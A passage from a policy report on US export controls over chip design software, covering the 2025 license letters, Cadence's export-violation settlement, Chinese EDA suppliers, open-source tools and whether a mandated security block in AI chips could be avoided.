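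Cadence therefore seems to have received much of the revenue from the paused sales later. Some Chinese customers may also have placed orders early in case BIS imposed the ban again, but the published figures don't separate these orders from ordinary demand.

Cadence did better in China in 2025 than it had expected. Before the letters, it had predicted flat sales there, and in July it expected a slight increase. China accounted for about 13 per cent of its revenue that year, up from about 12 per cent in 2024, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Total revenue grew by 14 per cent, so sales in China probably grew by around a fifth, although the rounded shares make this uncertain.

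John Wall, Cadence's chief financial officer, said it was very difficult to work out how much Cadence's China business would have grown without the restrictions. The two companies have different products, contract dates and financial years, and customers can delay a purchase or bring it forward. Cadence (2025) reported that growth across its businesses had more than offset the restrictions, and it raised its forecast for the year. The two companies' results are good evidence that the vendors could survive a short ban, but much weaker evidence about a long one, because most customers probably expected this ban to end, or at least had working tools while they waited.

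### The Cadence export case

On 28 July 2025, less than four weeks after BIS withdrew the letters, Cadence announced that it had settled criminal and civil cases over earlier sales to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. In February 2015, the US government had added the university to the Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special export licence requirements. According to Paul, Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*, the university had used American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions.

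Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply the university under another name, Central South CAD Center. Cadence admitted to 56 violations between September 2015 and September 2020, involving hardware, software and design technology worth $45.3 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Prosecutors also said Cadence had transferred some of the products to Phytium, a Chinese chip company linked to the university. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay a total of about $141 million, roughly three times the value of the sales.

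There had been clues to the customer's identity. The Department of Justice notes that Cadence's records listed Central South CAD Center at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, while the university's campus had an address at 54 Deya Road. The centre had been a customer since at least 2002. Paul, Weiss describes allegations that employees communicated directly with university staff and tried to hide who was using the products.

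The case helps explain why the vendors responded quickly to the May letters. Cadence was still under investigation at the time, and its competitors could see that selling to the wrong customer might lead to criminal charges. If a government ordered the vendors to support a security block, it could expect them to take the order seriously.

But the case also shows the limits of relying on a vendor to police its customers. The forbidden sales went on for five years. BIS sent Cadence an "is informed" letter about Central South CAD Center only in November 2021, more than a year after the sales stopped, and the settlement came almost four years later. A security-block rule would require harder checks. A salesperson can compare two street addresses, but may never see a customer's chip design and would have no simple way to tell whether the customer had wired a root of trust correctly.

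### Why was this easier than adding a security block?

The letters show that BIS can get all three vendors to act with very little preparation. It did not need new legislation, a public consultation or a long published rule. BIS also reached Siemens, a German company, by addressing its notice to an American business, Siemens Industry Software Inc., which responded from Plano, Texas. A security-block order addressed to the same business would probably reach Siemens just as easily.

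However, the vendors could comply in May by doing less. Synopsys did not fully understand the restrictions, but it could avoid breaking them by stopping its sales in China until it did. It would have no similarly safe response to an unclear order to add a security block. Applying the order to too many chips would disrupt customers who made phones or network equipment, while applying it to too few would violate it. Before changing any software, Synopsys would need to know which chips the order covered, which blocks the government had approved, and what a correct connection looked like.

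The ban also needed no new product, so vendors could stop sending files and renewal keys within days and restore access almost as fast. Under the optimistic timetable for a security block, preparing the tools would take six months and designing the chip another 12. If BIS had ordered the block on 23 May 2025 and cancelled the order on 2 July, the vendors would still have been planning their software updates at that point, and no finished chip would have changed.

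The letters also did not show how the vendors' most important customers would react. China accounted for 13 per cent of Cadence's revenue in 2025, while the Americas accounted for 43 to 49 per cent in each quarter. A rule for nearly all AI chips would affect large American designers, which could complain to Congress, challenge the rule in court or offer the vendors money to develop their products differently. Chinese customers had to rely mainly on their government to negotiate for them. The vendors' willingness to cut off those customers is weak evidence that Synopsys would put an unwanted circuit into a chip for NVIDIA, a Synopsys shareholder.

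Letters could still be useful because they would let BIS bind all three vendors at almost the same time. In 2025, Synopsys received its letter six days after the other two, but that gap was too short for anyone to change tools. For IP blocks, BIS would need to write to more companies or publish a regulation that applied to everyone.

### What if the government trades the rule away?

The US imposed and lifted the 2025 restrictions as its trade talks with China developed, and software was soon part of the bargaining again. On 10 October 2025, after China announced wider controls on rare earths, President Trump threatened to impose export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. The phrase was broad enough to include chip design software, though he did not specifically mention it. The two governments agreed to a truce at the end of October, and the threatened controls did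 not take effect.

In its February 2026 forecast for the year, Cadence assumed that export controls would stay much the same and expected China to provide 12 to 13 per cent of its revenue. This is a reasonable way for a software company to plan, because it can suspend sales, revise its forecast and wait if the rules change.

A chip designer would find it harder to adapt. Once it had built a security block into an accelerator, it couldn't remove the circuit if two governments reached an agreement. It might have spent a year on the extra engineering and lost foreign customers, while a competitor that delayed the work avoided both. If designers expected the government to trade the rule away in negotiations, many would do as little as possible until they had to submit a finished design.

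Congress could make the rule more durable by putting it in a statute, which BIS could not cancel by sending three letters. But if the law left the details to the Commerce Department, a future administration might approve a weaker block or grant generous exemptions during trade talks. After a trade deal, a government could stop asking for reports but leave in place a block that only proves a chip's identity. If the block needed regular operating licences, somebody would have to keep issuing them for as long as the chips were in use, or the chips would stop working after the dispute had ended.

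## Could chip designers switch to other tools and IP?

A designer that disliked the rule could try to do without the suppliers. Chinese companies have been trying for years, because US export controls keep some of them from buying American tools. They can now replace many individual products, but probably not the complete set of tools needed to design an advanced digital chip. Designers in the United States and allied countries could replace some of their licensed IP, but they have no realistic alternative to the tools of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens for chips on the newest processes.

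### What Chinese design tools can do

Morgan Stanley estimated that the three vendors earned 82 per cent of China's EDA revenue in 2024, according to a news article on SemiWiki's forum. Liu Weiping, who chairs Empyrean, the largest Chinese tool company, put domestic suppliers' share at 20 per cent in *华大九天董事长刘伟平：后摩尔时代工具革命 EDA开辟芯片设计新路径* (杨, 2026) and hoped it would reach at least half within three to five years.

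Empyrean is still small. Its revenue grew by 8.4 per cent in 2025 to RMB 1.325 billion (about $185 million), according to its auditor, 大信会计师事务所. The financial news site 中财网's *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026) puts the company sixth in the world with about 1.5 per cent of the market, though its share of the broader $18 billion market that includes IP would be nearer 1 per cent. Empyrean spent 65 per cent of its revenue, or about $120 million, on research and development. Synopsys spends about 34 per cent of its far larger revenue, or roughly $2.4 billion, although some of that goes on IP and engineering simulation.

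Liu says that a chip project needs about 60 core tools, from design to packaging and testing, and that Empyrean has usable products for 80 per cent of them, or about 48. That coverage isn't enough on its own, because a team that lacks one essential tool can't finish its chip.

Empyrean's gaps are in digital design, the part that matters most for an AI accelerator. The company has complete flows for analogue, memory, radio and display chips but is still connecting its separate digital tools into one flow, according to 中财网's *华大九天Q3盈利暴增11倍 数字EDA全流程拐点将至* (2026). It is filling the gaps through deals with other Chinese companies. It paid RMB 149 million for a stake in X-Times, which makes place-and-route software, according to 中财网's *华大九天全流程突破叠加3DIC放量 业绩加速拐点已现* (2026). 中财网's *华大九天收并购提速 EDA国产化核心受益* (2026) reports that in early November it was also planning to buy Easy-Logic, whose tools make late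 corrections to a netlist without repeating the whole synthesis.

Other Chinese companies cover some of the same steps. X-Epic and UniVista concentrate on verification, and Giga Design Automation sells synthesis and place-and-route tools.

| Step | Chinese suppliers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and emulation | X-Epic, UniVista | Products on sale |
| Synthesis | Giga Design Automation | Products on sale, little public evidence from advanced chips |
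| Test insertion | UniVista, Empyrean's partners | Empyrean is filling a gap |
| Place and route | X-Times, Giga Design Automation | Empyrean relies on X-Times to fill a gap |
| Late netlist changes | Easy-Logic | Empyrean plans to buy the company |
| Layout and power checks | Empyrean | Products on sale, including some for stacked chips |
| Analogue design | Empyrean | Complete flow |

Huawei has encouraged several of these efforts. Its investment arm has bought stakes in small tool companies, and in 2023 Huawei said that it and its Chinese partners had developed the tools needed for chips at 14 nanometres and above. In October 2025, Qiyunfang, a subsidiary of the Huawei-linked equipment maker SiCarrier, introduced two products for designing circuit boards, but these don't fill the gaps in chip design tools.

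How easily designers could switch also depends on the manufacturing process. By mid-2025 Empyrean's analogue simulator supported processes down to 4 nanometres, and some of its digital tools supported 5 nanometres. But a tool can support a process before anyone has completed a chip with it. Empyrean has also prepared process design kits for more than 70 per cent of the processes at Chinese foundries. Most of those processes are old, so the figure is weak evidence that Empyrean covers the few that can make a competitive AI chip.

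### Which chips have Chinese companies made with them?

Liu says Empyrean has more than 700 customers worldwide and helped them develop over 4,000 kinds of chip in 2025. This is good evidence that the products work, but many of those chips are probably simple, and Empyrean may have supplied only one of the many tools used to design each. For example, a designer can use Synopsys for synthesis and Cadence for place and route, then check the layout with Empyrean software.

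The claims about stacked chips are more relevant to AI. In the summer of 2026, Huawei proposed making chips faster by shortening the time signals take to travel, instead of relying on smaller transistors. One method, which it calls logic folding, splits a circuit across several layers of silicon so that a long horizontal wire becomes a short vertical one. The approach suits a country that can't buy the best manufacturing equipment. It also needs new software that can place, time and check several layers together.

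Empyrean says customers have used its stacked-chip tools in successful tape-outs. 中财网 adds that Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, uses the tools and that one verification step now takes one or two days. Neither account names a chip. There also appears to be no public record of a large AI accelerator designed entirely with Chinese tools, from RTL to sign-off.

Huawei's Ascend processors show that a company can keep designing AI chips after losing normal access to American software. The US government restricted Huawei's purchases in 2019, and the company has since released several new Ascend models. Huawei hasn't published a list of the tools it used to design them. It may have combined Chinese products, its own software, and copies of American tools installed before the restrictions.

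### Whom would the block reach in China?

A security block distributed through American chip design tools can reach only companies that receive those tools. Huawei and other Chinese AI chip designers on the Entity List, such as Biren and Moore Threads, can't normally buy them, so they would not receive the block.

A Chinese designer that isn't on the list has more choice, but vendors still need an export licence to knowingly supply it with tools for an advanced chip made in China. If the designer uses a foundry outside China, the chip may exceed the US limits on transistors and memory. Few Chinese companies can therefore design a powerful AI chip with current American tools and get it made.

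| Designer | Access to American tools | Would the block reach its AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company on the Entity List | Normally none | No |
| Other Chinese company, advanced chip made in China | Needs an export licence | Rarely |
| Other Chinese company, chip made abroad | Often available | Yes, but foundry rules already limit these chips |
| Chinese designer of phone or network chips | Mostly available | Probably outside the rule |
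| American or allied designer | Available | Yes |

The chips that worry the US government most are mainly in the first two rows, where the rule would have almost no effect. The fourth row contains much of the vendors' Chinese business. These customers might leave even if the rule didn't cover them, because they would know that the vendors had changed the tools to add or check for a circuit the US government wanted. A phone chip designer couldn't be sure that a later rule would exempt its products too.

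The rule could still be worthwhile for American and allied chips smuggled into China, since their designers use American tools. But this is a reason to regulate those designers, and Chinese customers could receive a separate version of the software without the new function. Synopsys would then have to persuade those customers that the two versions really were different.

### Would it take China too long to replace the tools?

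Supporters of the rule could reply that Chinese customers would have no alternative for years. The history of Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens, partly supports them. Kundojjala and colleagues describe how Mentor was the largest EDA vendor in the late 1980s when it decided to rewrite all its software from scratch. The new version, Release 8.0, arrived years late in 1992 and was slow and full of faults. Cadence overtook Mentor in the meantime. Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that no start-up can build a rival platform from scratch, which may be why Empyrean is buying stakes in companies that already have the tools it lacks.

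The sales figures also suggest that China's progress is gradual. 吴 and 胡 (2025), in *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, forecast that the Chinese market would grow by 20 per cent to RMB 22.2 billion in 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, Chinese suppliers would need the following growth to go from 20 to 50 per cent of it:

- In three years: 2.5 × 1.2³ = 4.3 times today's sales, or about 63 per cent a year
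- In five years: 2.5 × 1.2⁵ = 6.2 times today's sales, or about 44 per cent a year

Empyrean is growing more slowly than this. Its revenue rose by 19.3 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to 浦 and 陈's *华大九天(301269)：26Q3业绩明显加速 数字全流程与AI产品布局日益完善* (2026). In the first half of the year, its software sales grew by only 4.9 per cent and its technical services by 53.9 per cent. Total revenue rose by almost 30 per cent in the third quarter, but 苏 and 刘's *华大九天(301269)：Q3营收增长提速 发布AI平台* (2026) forecasts growth of only about 17 per cent in 2027 and 15 per cent in 2028. Other brokers forecast more than 40 per cent a year, but Empyrean has not grown nearly that fast recently. Liu's target looks optimistic unless smaller Chinese companies grow much faster.

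But market share is a poor guide to when China could escape the rule. Most customers will switch only when a new tool is cheaper or better, but a company under sanctions needs only one working design flow, even if its engineers have to spend months correcting the results by hand. Chinese foundries' best processes are roughly in the 5 to 7 nanometre range, so a Chinese tool company doesn't have to match Synopsys at 2 nanometres to be useful to designers who can only manufacture in China.

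Even if the government ordered the security block today, the first chips containing it would probably reach customers in two to six years. Liu expects Chinese companies to complete their design flow and make it work well on mainstream processes within three to five years. Chinese customers could start switching tools as soon as the US government proposed the rule, so much of the rule's effect on their choice of tools would come before it affected their chips.

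Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly argues that export controls generally can delay China's technological progress but can't secure lasting US leadership. A delay may be enough when the aim is to deny China something now, but it is of little use for a security block, which has to be in the chips throughout their working lives.

### The vendors still want Chinese customers

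Synopsys's position in China is already weakening. China's share of its revenue fell from 16 per cent in its 2024 financial year to 12 per cent in 2025, partly because acquiring Ansys made the rest of the company larger. Kundojjala and colleagues report that local companies have gained share on older manufacturing processes, and that Synopsys's management expects China to grow more slowly than the rest of the business in 2026.

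Synopsys hopes AI will help it compete. On 30 September 2026, it announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, an AI model for chip design (Synopsys, 2026). 杨 (2026) reports that OpenAI will license Synopsys's tools to develop the model and that the two companies will share revenue.

Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, then told Nikkei Asia that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to offer similar products in China. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed the interview on 9 October. *芯片设计变天！EDA龙头新思科技探索与中国AI实验室合作* (快科技, 2026) adds that he acknowledged Synopsys has to follow US government rules. He named no Chinese partner, and exploring a partnership is a much earlier step than selling a product.

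If Synopsys goes ahead, a Chinese model would run American design tools, and Chinese customers would have a reason to keep paying for them. A compulsory security block would work against this plan. China questioned NVIDIA in 2025 about an alleged backdoor without identifying one, and if the block were compulsory, Chinese regulators could cite a published US rule.

### Replacing licensed IP blocks

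Designers can replace IP more easily than tools, in China and elsewhere. VeriSilicon, based in Shanghai, is among the world's ten largest IP licensors. Innosilicon sells memory and PCIe interfaces, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, designs processor cores. An order to Arm, Synopsys and Rambus would not apply to these companies. It might help them, because they could advertise IP blocks that the US government had no influence over.

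The main alternative for processor cores is RISC-V. A designer can license a finished core from SiFive in the United States or Andes in Taiwan, use a free design, or write its own. The organisation that maintains the standard moved to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried that US trade rules might disrupt it. A government could order SiFive to bundle a root of trust with its cores, but nobody sells the free designs, so there is no IP licence that could require one.

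RISC-V suits the small control processors in an accelerator, so a designer could use it to avoid a security block that Arm had bundled with its cores. But a RISC-V core, like any other circuit, still has to go through synthesis, place-and-route and sign-off tools from a vendor such as Synopsys, so switching wouldn't avoid a check in the layout rules.

Memory and PCIe interfaces take more work to replace. The digital controller is ordinary RTL, and an experienced team can write it from the published standard. The analogue part has to send signals over wires at very high speed, and engineers usually need to manufacture and measure test chips before they can rely on it. They have to repeat much of this work for every new manufacturing process. A team that develops its own interfaces also has to keep up with new standards, such as those for HBM4 memory, LPDDR6 memory and links that carry 224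 gigabits per second.

Specialists also struggle to keep up with new manufacturing processes, as Synopsys struggled with Intel's 18A. A start-up with one chip to sell probably couldn't develop its own interfaces, because the work might delay its product by a year or more.

### Why advanced foundries limit the choice of tools

An American or allied designer that wanted to avoid the three big vendors would have few commercial alternatives. The largest independent companies include Keysight, which specialises in electronic measurement and simulation, and Zuken, which makes software for circuit boards and chip packages. Neither sells the full set of tools needed to design a digital chip.

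OpenROAD, the best-known free alternative, takes a design from RTL to finished layout. DARPA started funding it in 2018, around the time the agency was planning its programme to automate chip security. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego led the project, which aimed to produce a layout within 24 hours without human help. Engineers have used OpenROAD for hundreds of chips, mostly small designs on 130- and 180-nanometre processes, and have also tried it at 12 nanometres.

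A government would have almost no control over an open-source tool like OpenROAD. It could pay the developers to add a function that inserts a security block into chip designs, but anyone could download the code, delete that function and use the rest. If OpenROAD could produce a competitive AI accelerator, any rule that relied on the synthesis or place-and-route software would fail.

The open-source tool OpenROAD can't replace commercial tools for advanced chips at present, mainly because of the foundries. At 3 nanometres, a layout has to satisfy more than 25,000 rules. Engineers must also check the chip's timing under 20 to 30 or more combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature, compared with five to seven at 28 nanometres. The foundry supplies these rules and models in confidential files made for the commercial vendors' tools, so volunteers can't publish an open-source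 version. A private company could adapt OpenROAD under its own agreement with the foundry, but it would have to repeat much of the vendors' work, and the foundry would still require approved tools for the final sign-off checks.

The cost of a faulty chip discourages designers from trying unfamiliar tools. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that correcting and remaking a faulty advanced chip costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by 6 to 12 months. If unfamiliar tools raised the chance of such a failure by 10 percentage points, they would add an average of $5 million to $10 million in costs and 18 to 36 days of delay, before counting the engineers' time. Most designers would probably accept a simple identity block to avoid that risk, but they might switch if a block that could shut down the chip lost them a large foreign market.

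Chip designers could avoid the rule by using older versions of the commercial tools, but only for a while. Engineers often keep the same version throughout a project, because an update can change their results. A company could start a chip just before the rule took effect and finish it with unmodified software, as long as its tool licence lasted. The next chip would be harder, because a new manufacturing process needs recent tools and the old licence keys eventually expire. Designers might avoid the rule for one generation of chips, or for more if they stay on an old process.

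TSMC's requirements help keep American designers from switching tools, but they don't matter to a Chinese company that TSMC won't serve. Chinese tool companies can work directly with Chinese foundries, which can decide which sign-off tools to accept and have their own reasons to support a domestic design flow.

### Could AI agents write the replacements?

AI already helps to design many commercial chips, but mostly by operating existing tools. Cadence's Cerebrus program, for example, repeatedly adjusts the settings of Cadence's other design software based on the results of each run. Kundojjala and colleagues report that its use grew from 180 tape-outs in early 2023 to more than 1,000 two years later. MediaTek used it to shrink a chip by 5 per cent and reduce its power use by more than 6 per cent. These real products are strong evidence that AI helps with chip design, but relying on Cerebrus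 makes a customer more dependent on Cadence.

GPT-Synopsys should work similarly. An engineer will set a goal for speed, area or power, and the model will run Synopsys's tools, interpret the output and change the design until it has a result for the engineer to review. If customers use the model through an online service, Synopsys could update it for everyone at once. That would make a security rule easier to enforce than with software on customers' own computers, where old copies can remain in use.

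Liu told the China Securities Journal's 杨 that agents would take over much of design and optimisation but would use EDA tools, not replace them. Liu expected simulation, verification and sign-off to stay much as they are, with people judging the results. Empyrean's new AI platform follows this plan. It uses Chinese open models to produce designs and Empyrean's sign-off software to check them, according to 苏 and 刘. The technical argument is sound for sign-off, although tool vendors have a commercial interest in making it. Sign-off predictions have to match real silicon, and an AI agent can't learn a foundry's unpublished measurements by writing better code.

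Synthesis tools would be easier to replace than sign-off tools. An equivalence checker can prove that a netlist matches the RTL whichever program produced it, so a designer could use an AI-written synthesis tool without trusting it. The netlist might be slower or larger than one from Synopsys's tool, but it wouldn't contain an unwanted circuit. If such tools became competitive, they would weaken any scheme that inserts the security block during synthesis long before they weakened a check at sign-off.

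AI-written circuits have been manufactured, but the published examples are far simpler than an AI accelerator. In 2023 researchers at New York University used GPT-4 to write the RTL for a small 8-bit processor, which a foundry made on a 130-nanometre process. The Chinese Academy of Sciences used its own AI methods to design a 32-bit RISC-V processor, made at 65 nanometres, that performed about as well as an Intel 486 from around 1990. The academy has since introduced a broader AI system that it hopes will do much of human designers' work, according to SemiWiki.

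Newer models can write much more complicated RTL than these examples suggest. There still appears to be no public example of a production AI accelerator made with AI-written design tools, or with a high-speed memory interface that AI designed from scratch. Agents will probably affect digital IP first, because they can write a controller from a public standard and test it against millions of simulated inputs. A start-up that now has to license a PCIe controller might soon be able to produce one itself, though it would still need the analogue circuits. A government working through IP licensors would then have less influence over new chip companies, the customers it could otherwise reach most easily.
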